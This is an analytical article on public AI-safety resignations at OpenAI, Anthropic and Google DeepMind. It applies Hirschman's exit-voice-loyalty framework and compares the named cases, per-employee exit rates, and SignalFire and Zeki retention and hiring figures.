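# Why Anthropic and Google DeepMind have seen few public safety resignations

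## What a public safety resignation is, and five explanations for its rarity

A public safety resignation is a voluntary departure from an AI company by someone who publicly gives the employer's, or the industry's, handling of AI risk as a main reason. The term applies mostly to the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. Most people who resigned this way between 2023 and 2025 left OpenAI, many of them in 2024. Very few left Anthropic or Google DeepMind. As late as September 2026, the Fortune reporter Beatrice Nolan wrote that Anthropic "has largely avoided these rebukes", although her article, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), was about an exception. Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with public statements that year, and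 Alex Turner left Google DeepMind with one, so any claim that such resignations are few should specify the period it covers.

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the group left mainly because it felt OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and were not trustworthy enough to control the technology, though some of her sources also cite a personal conflict between Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a safety team before a product. Most of its early staff came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose adherents came to rank AI among the most neglected risks. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and it listed its shares in November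 2026.

Google DeepMind has no comparable founding quarrel. Alphabet, Google's parent company, formed it in 2023 by merging Google Brain, an in-house research group, with DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, runs the combined lab, which makes the Gemini models. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* recounts that he sold DeepMind on the condition that Google would not allow the kind of military use of its work that it now permits. The lab's best-known resignations of 2026 concern military use.

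### Which departures count

Coxon's resignation is the clear case because he left by choice, under his own name, and gave AI risk as his reason. In September 2026, after three years of research on how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, he announced his departure in a long social media post, writing that "neither company is acting responsibly."

The nearest scholarly precedent for defining a public resignation is *Resignation in Protest*, a 1975 study of American and British government officials by Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck. They required criticism that was "reasonably loud, clear, and, above all, attributable", as Shapiro (1976) reports in *Book Review*, and they accepted it from six months before the resignation to two years after. Nolan cites three unnamed former Anthropic employees for the view that the company has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious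 culture. Their criticism doesn't count under this test because nobody can attribute it to a person. The totals for 2025 and 2026 are also not final, because people who left quietly in those years may still speak within the two-year window.

People who leave quietly fall outside the definition, whatever their motives. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in 2026 after the company had agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon. In a note added to his essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Turner welcomed Dean's exit as honouring a pledge Dean had made in 2018, but said that no public information tied it to the deal. There can always be ordinary reasons for leaving, too. Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026) attributes the lab's troubles that summer to the causes in its title. But leaving quietly doesn't prove that someone was content.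 Shapiro's counterexample is Thomas Jefferson, who left Washington's cabinet in 1793 without open criticism but had privately encouraged James Madison to attack its policy in print.

Sharma is a borderline case. He headed Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, and his farewell letter of February 2026 warned that "the world is in peril". CNN (2026) placed him in a wave of people who raised the alarm as they left. But Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* noted that he did not specify why he was leaving. The closest he came was a remark about how hard it is to let values govern actions, so a strict definition would exclude him.

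A move to a rival counts as a public safety resignation from the old employer only if the person publicly gives safety as the reason. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, did so in 2024 and then joined Anthropic. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes his move as part of a pattern in which OpenAI's most safety-focused researchers migrate to Anthropic. Unlike Coxon, someone who makes such a move has rejected one lab's conduct but not AI development as a whole. Dismissals do not count because the employer made the decision, though the two sides may disagree about whether the person resigned or was dismissed. When Timnit Gebru, co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, left in December 2020, Google said it had accepted her resignation and she said it had fired her.

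Resignations over military and immigration contracts are the hardest to classify, and the number of public safety resignations at Google DeepMind depends on whether they count. Turner first objected to Google's sales of cloud services to suppliers of US immigration enforcement, then campaigned inside the company against unrestricted military use of AI. Announcing his essay under the name turntrout, he said that Google sold AI to the military "without restrictions against killer robots or mass spying". Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left in October 2026 over work with the American and Israeli militaries. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, explicitly separates her reasons from fears of an AI apocalypse. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist who left the same month, gave both military and safety reasons. 王 (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, a Chinese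 account of BBC interviews, reports him saying that Google's governance is inadequate both for military AI and for developing superintelligence safely.

There is a decent argument for including all of them, because a weapon that selects targets with too little human oversight is on most lists of AI risks, and critics of the contracts doubt that the technology is reliable enough for war. But part of the complaint is about the customer, and Turner's objection to cloud sales would stand even if no AI were involved. A narrow count includes only Kirsch, while a wide count adds Turner and Liguori. Kirsch also passes the Weisband and Franck test on timing. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* quotes him protesting publicly in late April, between five and six months before he left.

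### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual terms for such choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, which describes how people respond when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Exit is the cruder signal because managers who lose customers learn that something is wrong, but need a complaint to learn what it is.

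Hirschman thought that exit weakens voice, because people who relieve their discontent by leaving no longer press for change from within. In his example, a state school declines and the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools. Those parents would also have been the most effective critics, and the school's officials may even welcome the quiet.

In his account, loyalty is an attachment that delays exit but doesn't prevent it. A loyal member stays longer than an indifferent one would, and in the meantime has a reason to try voice. A lab with loyal staff could therefore see almost no departures over safety for years, then several close together once people gave up on changing it from inside.

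The school example fits OpenAI fairly well, because its worried staff could move to a rival that advertised itself as more careful. If worried staff at Anthropic believe every other lab is worse, they have no better lab to join, though they can still leave frontier AI altogether. Hirschman expected people with few alternatives to speak up where they are. Coxon described colleagues who understand the risks but stay in the race because they think no rival would behave as responsibly.

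Barry (1974), in *Review Article*, identified a weakness in Hirschman's scheme, calling loyalty an "ad hoc equation-filler" that could account for almost any outcome. He also pointed out that people make two decisions, whether to leave and whether to speak, while Hirschman had tended to treat exit and voice as alternatives. Coxon left and spoke. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, stayed and said publicly that AI had a better than one-in-ten chance of wiping out humanity in the next ten years (*Who Can Say No?*, 2026). Dean left without publicly linking his exit to the Pentagon deal. Other people stay and say nothing, and outsiders cannot tell how many of them are worried. Loyalty may account for some of that silence, since managers can take a complaint as disloyalty.

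Exit sometimes prompts voice instead of weakening it. Hirschman accepted this in a 1993 article on East Germany, where mass emigration in 1989 led people who wanted to stay to protest in the streets. On a far smaller scale, Coxon's post drew public agreement from Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, Nolan reported.

### Four factors behind one count

A public safety resignation requires both of Barry's decisions, and a count of such resignations mixes them. The expected number at one lab is a product:

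**public exits per year = safety-minded staff × yearly leaving rate × share leaving over safety × chance that such a leaver speaks**

"Safety-minded staff" means everyone who might leave over AI risk, and not just the safety teams; Coxon worked on training methods. Take two imaginary labs, with invented numbers:

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-minded staff | 300 | 300 |
| Yearly leaving rate | 0.10, so 30 leave | 0.20, so 60 leave |
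| Share leaving over safety | 0.10, so 3 people | 0.20, so 12 people |
| Chance that such a leaver speaks | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| Expected public exits per year | 1 | 1 |

Suppose three people leave Lab A over safety and twelve leave Lab B, but only one person from each lab says so publicly. Lab B has twice the leaving rate and twice the share of leavers who go over safety, but those leavers are a quarter as likely to speak. These differences cancel out (2 × 2 × 1/4 = 1), so the number of public resignations can't distinguish the two labs without outside information about at least one of these factors.

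These explanations differ in whether fewer people leave over safety, which reduces public exits, or those who leave say less, which mutes them. Muting deprives the public of warnings. Reducing is often healthier, but someone who stays only for the money may be as worried as someone who has left.

Public exits are so few that a single year without one is weak evidence about a lab's underlying rate. If exits are independent and average one a year, the count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events. The chance of a year with none is e⁻¹, about 37 per cent, and the chance of two or more is about 26 per cent. Even at an average of three a year, about one year in twenty would have none. Actual exits seem to cluster, as the February 2026 wave suggests, which makes a quiet year weaker evidence still. A lab that triples its safety-minded staff and changes nothing else should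 expect three times as many public exits, so part of the rise in Anthropic's exits in 2026 could reflect its growth.

Government resignations give some sense of how much the willingness to speak can vary. Weisband and Franck found that 8.7 per cent of American officials who resigned in the twentieth century did so in protest, against 53.8 per cent in Britain. They attributed the difference to the career consequences of protest. Only 3 per cent of the American protesters regained a post as good as the one they had left, compared with 20 per cent of those who left quietly. In Britain the protesters did slightly better than those who left quietly, at 45.2 per cent to 41.7, and Weisband and Franck attributed this to the seats in Parliament that gave ministers their own political base.

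The percentages are shares of everyone who resigned, so they combine the share who left over policy with the last factor, the chance of speaking. The sixfold gap could therefore mean that British ministers were freer to talk, or that they quarrelled over policy more often. Shapiro raised a similar doubt in 1976, that the figures could not show whether someone who resigned quietly had left on principle or had simply tired of Washington. Such rates also change over time. Weisband and Franck thought American protest resignations were becoming rarer, but *Should We Stay or Should We Go* (Clark, 2022) found more than one hundred principled resignations by federal officials in the first Trump administration.

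### The five explanations

Each of the five usual explanations for the low counts at Anthropic and Google DeepMind affects at least one of the four factors, and three of them lower the share of departing employees who leave over safety. Two contract terms used below are vesting, the schedule on which an employee comes to own granted shares, and a non-disparagement clause, which forbids a person from criticising a company.

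| Explanation | Factor it acts on | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Mission fit: people join because they share the lab's view of AI risk | Lowers the share leaving over safety, and perhaps the leaving rate | Safety-minded staff leave as fast as those at OpenAI, and for the same reasons |
| Equity: leaving means giving up valuable shares | Lowers the yearly leaving rate | Departures do not rise once staff own their shares and can sell them |
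| Arrivals from OpenAI: people who have already rejected one lab choose the next with care | Raises the number of safety-minded staff, but lowers the share leaving over safety | Former OpenAI staff leave over safety as often as their safety-minded colleagues |
| Contract terms: non-disparagement clauses and similar duties restrict speech | Lowers the chance that a leaver speaks | Leavers under no such restriction are just as quiet |
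| Internal dissent: staff complain inside the lab instead of leaving | Lowers the share leaving over safety | Labs that tolerate open dissent lose as many people over safety as labs that discourage it |

Individual cases are weak evidence for or against these explanations. Coxon had come from OpenAI, which counts against the third explanation, but how much depends on how many other arrivals stayed. According to 王, Liguori told the BBC that she is in principle barred from ever criticising Google, and she spoke anyway. Such a restriction therefore does not silence everyone, but the people it does silence are necessarily missing from the evidence.

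Internal dissent is also hard to test because people who complain are likely to be the most aggrieved, and would leave at a higher rate than their colleagues even if complaining helped. Turner and Kirsch both protested before they left, so speaking up did not prevent their exits, though it may have postponed them. In a 2017 game-theoretic model by the political scientists William Roberts Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder, complaints can change an organisation's behaviour if the person complaining has a viable option to leave and the organisation needs that person to stay. Senior AI researchers often meet both conditions, but junior staff with unvested shares may meet neither, so equity could make their complaints less effective as well as delay their exit.

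Two of the explanations, mission fit and arrivals from OpenAI, fit Anthropic much better than Google DeepMind because of Anthropic's founding story and early recruits. A low count of public safety resignations at Google DeepMind before 2026 would have to come mainly from pay, contracts or internal argument, or from fewer people ever having thought of leaving over AI risk.

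## How many people have resigned publicly, by lab

Through the end of 2025, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both seen few public safety resignations. Google had one borderline case and Anthropic had no prominent ones, while at least five people had left OpenAI with public criticism or warnings. Google DeepMind's count is no longer low, because five people left publicly between July and October 2026, compared with two known cases at OpenAI that year. Anthropic's is still low, with two cases and possibly a third in a workforce of more than 5,000.

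Those totals use a broad definition. The strict definition includes only people who gave the danger of AI systems themselves, or carelessness about it, as a main reason for resigning. The broad one also includes people who objected mainly to how a lab sells or uses its AI, and people who warned about AI as they left without saying that was why. On the strict definition, OpenAI had three cases up to the end of 2025 and one in 2026. Anthropic had one and Google DeepMind had two, all in 2026.

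### OpenAI

The best-known exits of 2024 came from Superalignment, OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent AI. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist, resigned within hours of each other that May, according to the newsletter Memorandum. *Senior Safety Researchers Departing AI Labs* (2026) quotes Leike as writing that safety culture and processes had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Sutskever had reportedly clashed with the company's leaders over safety too, but he meets neither definition because that account of his motives comes from other people.

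Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI since 2022, also left in 2024. In October 2026, New York Magazine published interviews with him and seven other former lab employees, which Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026) summarises in Chinese. Kokotajlo said that he had first tried to change the company from inside, and that its leaders were very good at listening, agreeing and then doing nothing. William Saunders, another member of Superalignment, also left that year and became a public critic, bringing the strict total for 2024 to three.

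Others besides these three were leaving. In August, Fortune (2024) reported an exodus of OpenAI researchers working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and quoted one critic's view that people focused on the subject were "being increasingly marginalized". Miles Brundage, who had led policy research, left in 2024 and later founded AVERI, an organisation that audits AI companies. He told New York Magazine that companies should not mark their own homework. His remark is a criticism of how labs handle risk but less clearly a reason for quitting, so he counts only under the broad definition. The same applies to Steven Adler, a safety researcher. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reported that he called the race to AGI a "very risky gamble" when he announced his exit in January 2025.

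OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned in February 2026 with a New York Times essay about the company's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued that users tell the chatbot about their health, relationships and religious beliefs, and that advertising built on that record could manipulate them in ways nobody yet knows how to prevent. She wrote that OpenAI "seems to have stopped asking the questions I'd joined to help answer", according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*. Her resignation is a broad case because her complaint is about a business model, though a reader who counts manipulation as an AI risk could reasonably call it strict.

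David Robinson's exit in October 2026 is easier to classify. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay in The Atlantic, he wrote that AI firms were not being "nearly careful enough", as quoted in The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He argued that OpenAI releases a product, looks for problems and then improves its guardrails, which guarantees periodic failures that grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted frontier labs to run more like nuclear plants or busy airports, where one person's mistake does not cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), the company had also reportedly dismissed three safety researchers for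 allegedly mishandling sensitive information. TechCrunch, Bot Mutiny's source for Robinson's exit, reported no connection between the dismissals and his exit.

### Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma's letter of February 2026 fits a broad definition of a public safety resignation, and Jacob Coxon's post of September fits a strict one. Coxon's resignation is hard to count against Anthropic alone, because he had moved there from OpenAI only in May, four months before he quit. His complaint was based on three years, most of which he spent at OpenAI.

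Jeff Wu may be the third case, though he criticised Anthropic only later. He worked at OpenAI for six years, part of that time on Superalignment, moved to Anthropic in 2024 and has since left. In the New York Magazine interviews he said that OpenAI played down the most extreme risks because it wanted the benefits of AI, while Anthropic stressed the risks and needed a story in which its competitors were evil. Huxiu points out that both arguments lead to building more powerful AI, but does not report when or why Wu left. If he left before 2026 partly because of AI risk, he is an exception to Anthropic's otherwise clean record for that period.

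Late critics may also be found among the signatories of a June 2024 open letter. Barrabi (2024), in *DOOMSD(A.I.) ALERT*, reported that current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the letter, which accused AI companies of having strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. But signing a letter about the industry does not show why someone left a particular job, and some signatories had not left.

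### Google DeepMind

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 and said he did so to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Most of the others on the list left because of a complaint. Hinton counts if leaving because of AI risk is enough, but not if the person must also blame someone's handling of it, because he made a point of saying that Google had behaved responsibly.

In July 2026 Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety, said he had resigned over Google's deal with the Pentagon (Kanchwala, 2026, *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*). Two of his AGI safety colleagues left in September for reasons unrelated to military contracts. Bilal Chughtai wrote that humanity might be running out of time to avoid catastrophic harm because AI capabilities were advancing faster than methods for aligning AI systems with what people want. He asked companies to slow down, disclose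 more and coordinate their pace. His departure counts as a public safety resignation in the strict sense, although he criticized the industry more than his employer.

Josh Engels is harder to classify. He had enjoyed his work at Google DeepMind and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (Kanchwala, 2026). He moved to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, because he thought the stakes were so high. He wrote that labs are working towards AI that builds its own successors, and that nobody knows how to make systems reliable enough for that. He warned about the industry, but he seems to have left because he thought he could do more good elsewhere, so he is a broad case.

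Of the two exits in October 2026, Andreas Kirsch's is a strict case because his complaint to the BBC, reproduced in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), covered superintelligence as well as military AI. The other, a broad case, is that of Sofia Liguori, who had joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids. In her resignation letter, she also attacked the race to deploy AI agents in general, calling it "a terrible idea" that would "definitely be a net evil". This complicates the contrast Biddle draws between her and people who fear an AI apocalypse.

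Five is a minimum for Google, where others certainly resigned publicly. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* mentions multiple employees who said publicly that they had resigned over the Pentagon deal. In October the BBC spoke to several tech workers who had recently left Google DeepMind over the contracts or were about to. Further cases may have followed in November and December.

### The named cases

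| Announced | Name and role | Lab | Stated reason or warning | Definition met | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, co-lead of Superalignment | OpenAI | Products came before safety | Strict | *Senior Safety Researchers Departing AI Labs* |
| 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo, governance researcher | OpenAI | Leaders heard concerns and did not act | Strict | Huxiu |
| 2024 | Miles Brundage, head of policy research | OpenAI | Companies need outside auditors | Broad | Huxiu |
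| January 2025 | Steven Adler, safety researcher | OpenAI | The race to AGI is a gamble | Broad | Nolan |
| February 2026 | Zoë Hitzig, researcher | OpenAI | Advertising in ChatGPT | Broad | Global News |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, head of Safeguards Research | Anthropic | A world in peril, from AI and other crises | Broad | Global News |
| July 2026 | Alex Turner, safety researcher | Google DeepMind | Pentagon deal without safeguards | Broad | Kanchwala |
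| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, training researcher | Anthropic | Labs are racing to superintelligence | Strict | Nolan |
| September 2026 | Bilal Chughtai, AGI safety researcher | Google DeepMind | Capabilities are outpacing alignment | Strict | Kanchwala |
| September 2026 | Josh Engels, AGI safety researcher | Google DeepMind | High stakes, better addressed at METR | Broad | Kanchwala |
| October 2026 | David Robinson, lead author of launch safety reports | OpenAI | Trial and error guarantees failures | Strict | The News International |
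| October 2026 | Andreas Kirsch, research scientist | Google DeepMind | Weak governance of military AI and superintelligence | Strict | Slashdot |
| October 2026 | Sofia Liguori, research engineer | Google DeepMind | Work with the US and Israeli militaries | Broad | Biddle |

The table does not list Saunders, Wu or Hinton, but the OpenAI totals include Saunders. Years without an entry are gaps in coverage, so people may have resigned in protest in those years.

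### Rates per employee

Raw totals favour small companies, and Anthropic was much smaller than OpenAI for most of the period. A fairer measure is exits per 1,000 employee-years, where one employee-year is one person working for one year. As a starting point, The Information reported that Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023 and 300 late that year, while OpenAI grew from 375 in February to 770.

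The estimates for the years in between assume that headcount grew at a constant percentage rate. If a company grows this way from A to B employees over T years, its staff work T × (B − A) / ln(B/A) employee-years. For Anthropic's growth from 300 people at the end of 2023 to 5,000 at the end of 2026, this gives 3 × 4,700 / 2.81, or about 5,000. Roughly 500 of those fall in 2024, 1,300 in 2025 and 3,200 in 2026. The years before 2024 add about 200. If OpenAI's headcount kept doubling every year after 2023, its staff worked about 3,300 employee-years in 2024 and 2025 together.

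| Lab and period | Employee-years | Strict exits (rate per 1,000) | Broad exits (rate per 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024–2025 | 3,300 | 3 (0.9) | 5 (1.5) |
| Anthropic, 2021–2025 | 2,000 | 0 known (0) | 0 known (0) |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 3,200 | 1 (0.3) | 2 (0.6) |

The broad figures include the strict cases. There are too few resignations to conclude much from the gap between the labs, although OpenAI's rate looks clearly higher. At OpenAI's strict rate, Anthropic would have had about one exit in 2025, with a 37 per cent chance of none. At OpenAI's broad rate, it would have had three exits over all 2,000 employee-years up to 2025, with a one-in-twenty chance of none, so we could not rule out that rate even if Anthropic had had no exits in that time.

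A direct comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic gives a similar answer. OpenAI accounted for about 65 per cent of their combined employee-years in 2024 and 2025. If employees at both labs had been equally likely to resign in protest, the chance that all three strict cases would come from OpenAI is 0.65³, or 27 per cent. For the five broad cases it is 12 per cent. If OpenAI really had ten exits and the press missed half of them, but missed none at Anthropic, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. Fortune's report of an exodus makes a larger number plausible, so OpenAI's rate was probably higher than Anthropic's. But several of the exits came from one team within a few months, so they weren't independent, which weakens the inference.

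Anthropic's two exits in 2026 are also poor evidence that its staff had become more willing to resign in protest. About 62 per cent of the employee-years in the company's history fall in that year, so if the resignation rate per employee had stayed constant, two exits would both fall in 2026 about 38 per cent of the time.

Chance is a less likely explanation for the change at Google DeepMind. If the lab had stayed the same size since 2023, five independent exits would all fall in the fourth year about once in a thousand times. But three of the five people objected to the same military contracts, so much of the increase may come from a single decision by Google. How Google DeepMind's rate compares with Anthropic's depends on its headcount. Five exits in 2026 match Anthropic's broad rate of 0.6 per 1,000 employees if about 8,000 people work at Google DeepMind, and exceed it if fewer do.

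These rates use the whole workforce, including sales staff and lawyers. If the share of safety-minded employees at Anthropic fell as the company grew from 300 people to 5,000, the rate among them in 2026 was higher than the table suggests. OpenAI has also grown so fast that Robinson, after three and a half years there, described himself as "among the longest-tenured employees."

### What press coverage distorts

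A count based on press reports includes only the exits that reporters notice, and some get far more attention than others. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Coxon's posts had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation. Someone who explains a departure to a few hundred followers may never be counted. The effect probably differs between labs and over time. A resignation from a company known for safety makes a better story, so the press may have covered Anthropic's exits in 2026 more thoroughly than OpenAI's. In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic was small and little known, and a critic's departure could easily have gone unreported.

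Coverage can also make exits look more clustered than they are. Kanchwala introduced the September resignations at Google DeepMind as coming "just days after" Coxon's. But Engels wrote that he had left three weeks before his post, which puts his departure in late August, before Coxon's. Coxon's post therefore cannot have caused him to leave, though it may have prompted him to speak publicly or reporters to pay attention.

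Reporters also group together people who left for different reasons. Global News placed Sharma and Hitzig in one wave of departures over "safety risks and ethical dilemmas", though he was worried about a series of crises and she about advertising. Nikitas (2026), in *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»*, listed ten people who had resigned and warned about AI by 19 September 2026, and noted that they shared no single demand. Some feared future systems, some feared the use of present ones, and others wanted researchers to be free to speak in public. Such lists are closer to the broad definition than to the strict one, and they make the number of people who quit over the danger of AI itself look larger than it is.

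The count can also be too low, because some people leave and say nothing. Google employees told the BBC that colleagues were scared to speak because of contract terms like Liguori's. A current Google DeepMind employee, who asked not to be named, said that "a lot of people have left" who felt strongly about its change of ethical position. If that is right, the five named cases are a small part of the total. Press reports don't show whether as many people have quietly left Anthropic or OpenAI.

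## What the retention and hiring figures show

Employment records include the people who leave quietly, whom press reports miss. The venture capital firm SignalFire and the British data company Zeki have each compared the frontier labs using such records, built from public information. In both sets of figures, Anthropic loses a smaller share of its staff each year than OpenAI does. Google DeepMind kept the people it hired up to early 2023 about as well as Anthropic did, though by 2026 it was recruiting far fewer people for each one who left. The records don't include anyone's reason for leaving, so they are evidence about only one of the four factors behind public safety resignations, the yearly leaving rate.

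### Two-year retention

SignalFire (2025) published its retention figures in a May report on the technology job market. It used LinkedIn profiles, where people enter their own employers and dates. For each company, it calculated what share of employees who had joined at least two years earlier were still there at the end of their second year. Jackson (2025), in *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta*, says the Anthropic group joined between 2021 and early 2023. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, wrongly described the 80 per cent figure as covering "employees hired over the last two years", most of whom could not yet have finished a second year.

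If a fixed share p of a group leaves each year, (1 − p)² of it remains after two years. The yearly leaving rate is therefore 1 minus the square root of the two-year retention rate.

| Company | Still employed after two years | Implied yearly leaving rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) reported a four-year retention rate of just over 52 per cent for engineers at major technology companies in 2024. That works out at about 15 per cent leaving each year, or 72 per cent remaining after two years. Anthropic and DeepMind kept more of their recruits than a typical large technology company, and OpenAI kept fewer.

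Meta's figure covers the whole company, because Meta AI has no separate LinkedIn profile, and Meta's AI researchers may have left much faster than that figure suggests. Jackson notes that only three of the 14 people who wrote the 2023 paper on the Llama model still worked at Meta in August 2025, a loss of about 46 per cent a year. DeepMind's figure mainly describes the old London lab, because most of the people it counts joined before Google merged the lab with Google Brain, whose staff probably listed Google as their employer. The figure may also be too high, since DeepMind reportedly keeps some researchers on salary for six to 12 months before they can join a rival, and they may not update their profiles until then.

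The retention figures cover all employees, so they depend partly on the mix of jobs. SignalFire (2026) reports yearly attrition of about 9 per cent for engineers at 12 large technology companies and about 13 per cent for sales and design staff. By 2026, human resources, finance and legal staff made up about 17 per cent of the workforce at six frontier labs. The report has no new retention figures for individual labs, and in January 2026 SignalFire was still quoting 80 per cent for Anthropic.

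### How firm the ranking is

SignalFire doesn't give the number of people behind each percentage. Anthropic's group was probably about 85 people, its entire staff at the start of 2023. If each of 85 people has an 80 per cent chance of staying, the standard error of the retention rate is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 85), or 4.3 percentage points, and the 95 per cent range is about 71 to 89 per cent. Anthropic's two-point lead over DeepMind is less than half a standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

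A small change in whom SignalFire counted would also erase Anthropic's lead over DeepMind. All seven of Anthropic's founders appear to have stayed, since its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) names them as the first members of the company that holds its controlling votes. Eighty per cent of 85 people is 68. If SignalFire counted the founders as employees, leaving them out gives 61 of 78, or 78 per cent, the same as DeepMind.

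Two unrecorded departures would have a similar effect, because each person accounts for 1.2 points. Jackson gives the example of two engineers, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, who had reportedly left Anthropic for Meta but had not changed their public profiles.

The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is less likely to be due to chance. OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023, so its group was perhaps 300 people. At that size, the standard error of the 13-point difference is about five points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in a hundred times.

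OpenAI's public safety resignations explain very little of this gap. Thirteen per cent of 300 people is 39, and the five known cases through 2025 would account for less than two percentage points even if all five belonged to the group. The rest of the gap must come from people who left for other reasons or left over safety without saying so.

It is doubtful how much of this applies to Anthropic today. About 85 early recruits amount to less than 2 per cent of its present workforce, and they joined when it was small and little known. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) argued that Anthropic and OpenAI were too small and too young for a good assessment of retention. SignalFire seems to have come to agree. Three months after publishing the 80 per cent figure, it left the newer AI labs out of the retention ranking in its August 2025 report because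 it lacked long-term data.

### Movement between the labs

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. For DeepMind the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. SignalFire acknowledged that some of this was to be expected, since Anthropic was the fashionable newcomer and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving team to recruit from.

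Headcounts for 2023 give a rough idea of how much of the OpenAI ratio comes from size. If people moved at random, the number going from one lab to another would be proportional to the first lab's staff multiplied by the second lab's hiring. OpenAI averaged about 570 employees that year and grew by 395, while Anthropic averaged about 190 and grew by 215. Random movement would therefore send about 1.6 people from OpenAI to Anthropic for each one going the other way (570 × 215 against 190 × 395). If SignalFire's ratio compares numbers of people, then after this adjustment, engineers who moved between the two preferred Anthropic by roughly five to one.

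That is a strong preference, but safety isn't necessarily the reason for it. SignalFire attributed it to researchers' autonomy, flexible working and clear career paths at Anthropic, and to Claude's popularity among developers, but did not mention safety.

### Arrivals and departures

Zeki's more recent analysis tracked 20,900 technical staff at 10 companies, including research scientists, machine-learning engineers and applied scientists. It excluded managers, executives and interns. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported the results in August 2026. Zeki's main measure is the arrivals-to-departures ratio, the number of people a company hires divided by the number who leave in the same period.

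| Lab | Arrivals per departure | Average yearly growth in these roles since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 in 2025 | 152% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 in 2025 | 97% |
| Meta | 3 in 2025 | Not reported |
| Google DeepMind | About 12 in the second quarter of 2023, about 2 in the third quarter of 2026 | 27% |

Much of a ratio of 22 hires per departure comes from growth rather than loyalty. If three labs each lose 10 of their 100 researchers in a year, their staff are equally likely to leave, but their ratios depend on how fast they grow. A lab that grows by 150 per cent must hire 160 people and has a ratio of 16. One that grows by 25 per cent hires 35 and has a ratio of 3.5, and one that doesn't grow hires 10 and has a ratio of 1. The same effect appears across whole industries. *Startup Hiring vs Departures by Industry in H1 2021 and 2025* (Walker, 2025) reports that financial technology startups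 hired 4.2 people for each departure in the first half of 2021, a boom period, and that many startup industries were shrinking by the first half of 2025.

Knowing the growth rate makes it possible to recover the leaving rate. If D people leave and the ratio is r, the lab hires rD people and grows by (r − 1)D. Dividing by the number of staff at the start of the year gives:

**yearly leaving rate = yearly growth ÷ (ratio − 1)**

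For Anthropic this is 1.52 ÷ 21, or about 7 per cent, and for OpenAI 0.97 ÷ 4.7, or about 21 per cent. Both are shares of the staff in January. A lab that doubles or more during the year has far more people who could leave by December. As shares of the average headcount, the rates are about 4 per cent for Anthropic and 14 per cent for OpenAI.

The weak point of this calculation is that it combines average growth rates since 2022 with ratios for 2025 alone. If OpenAI grew more slowly in 2025 than its average, its leaving rate was also lower than estimated. But even if Anthropic's growth had not slowed, OpenAI's would have had to fall from 97 to about 34 per cent for its leaving rate to match Anthropic's 7 per cent. Zeki's growth rate for Anthropic is at least plausible, since growing from 300 employees at the end of 2023 to 5,000 at the end of 2026 means growing by an average of 155 per cent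 a year.

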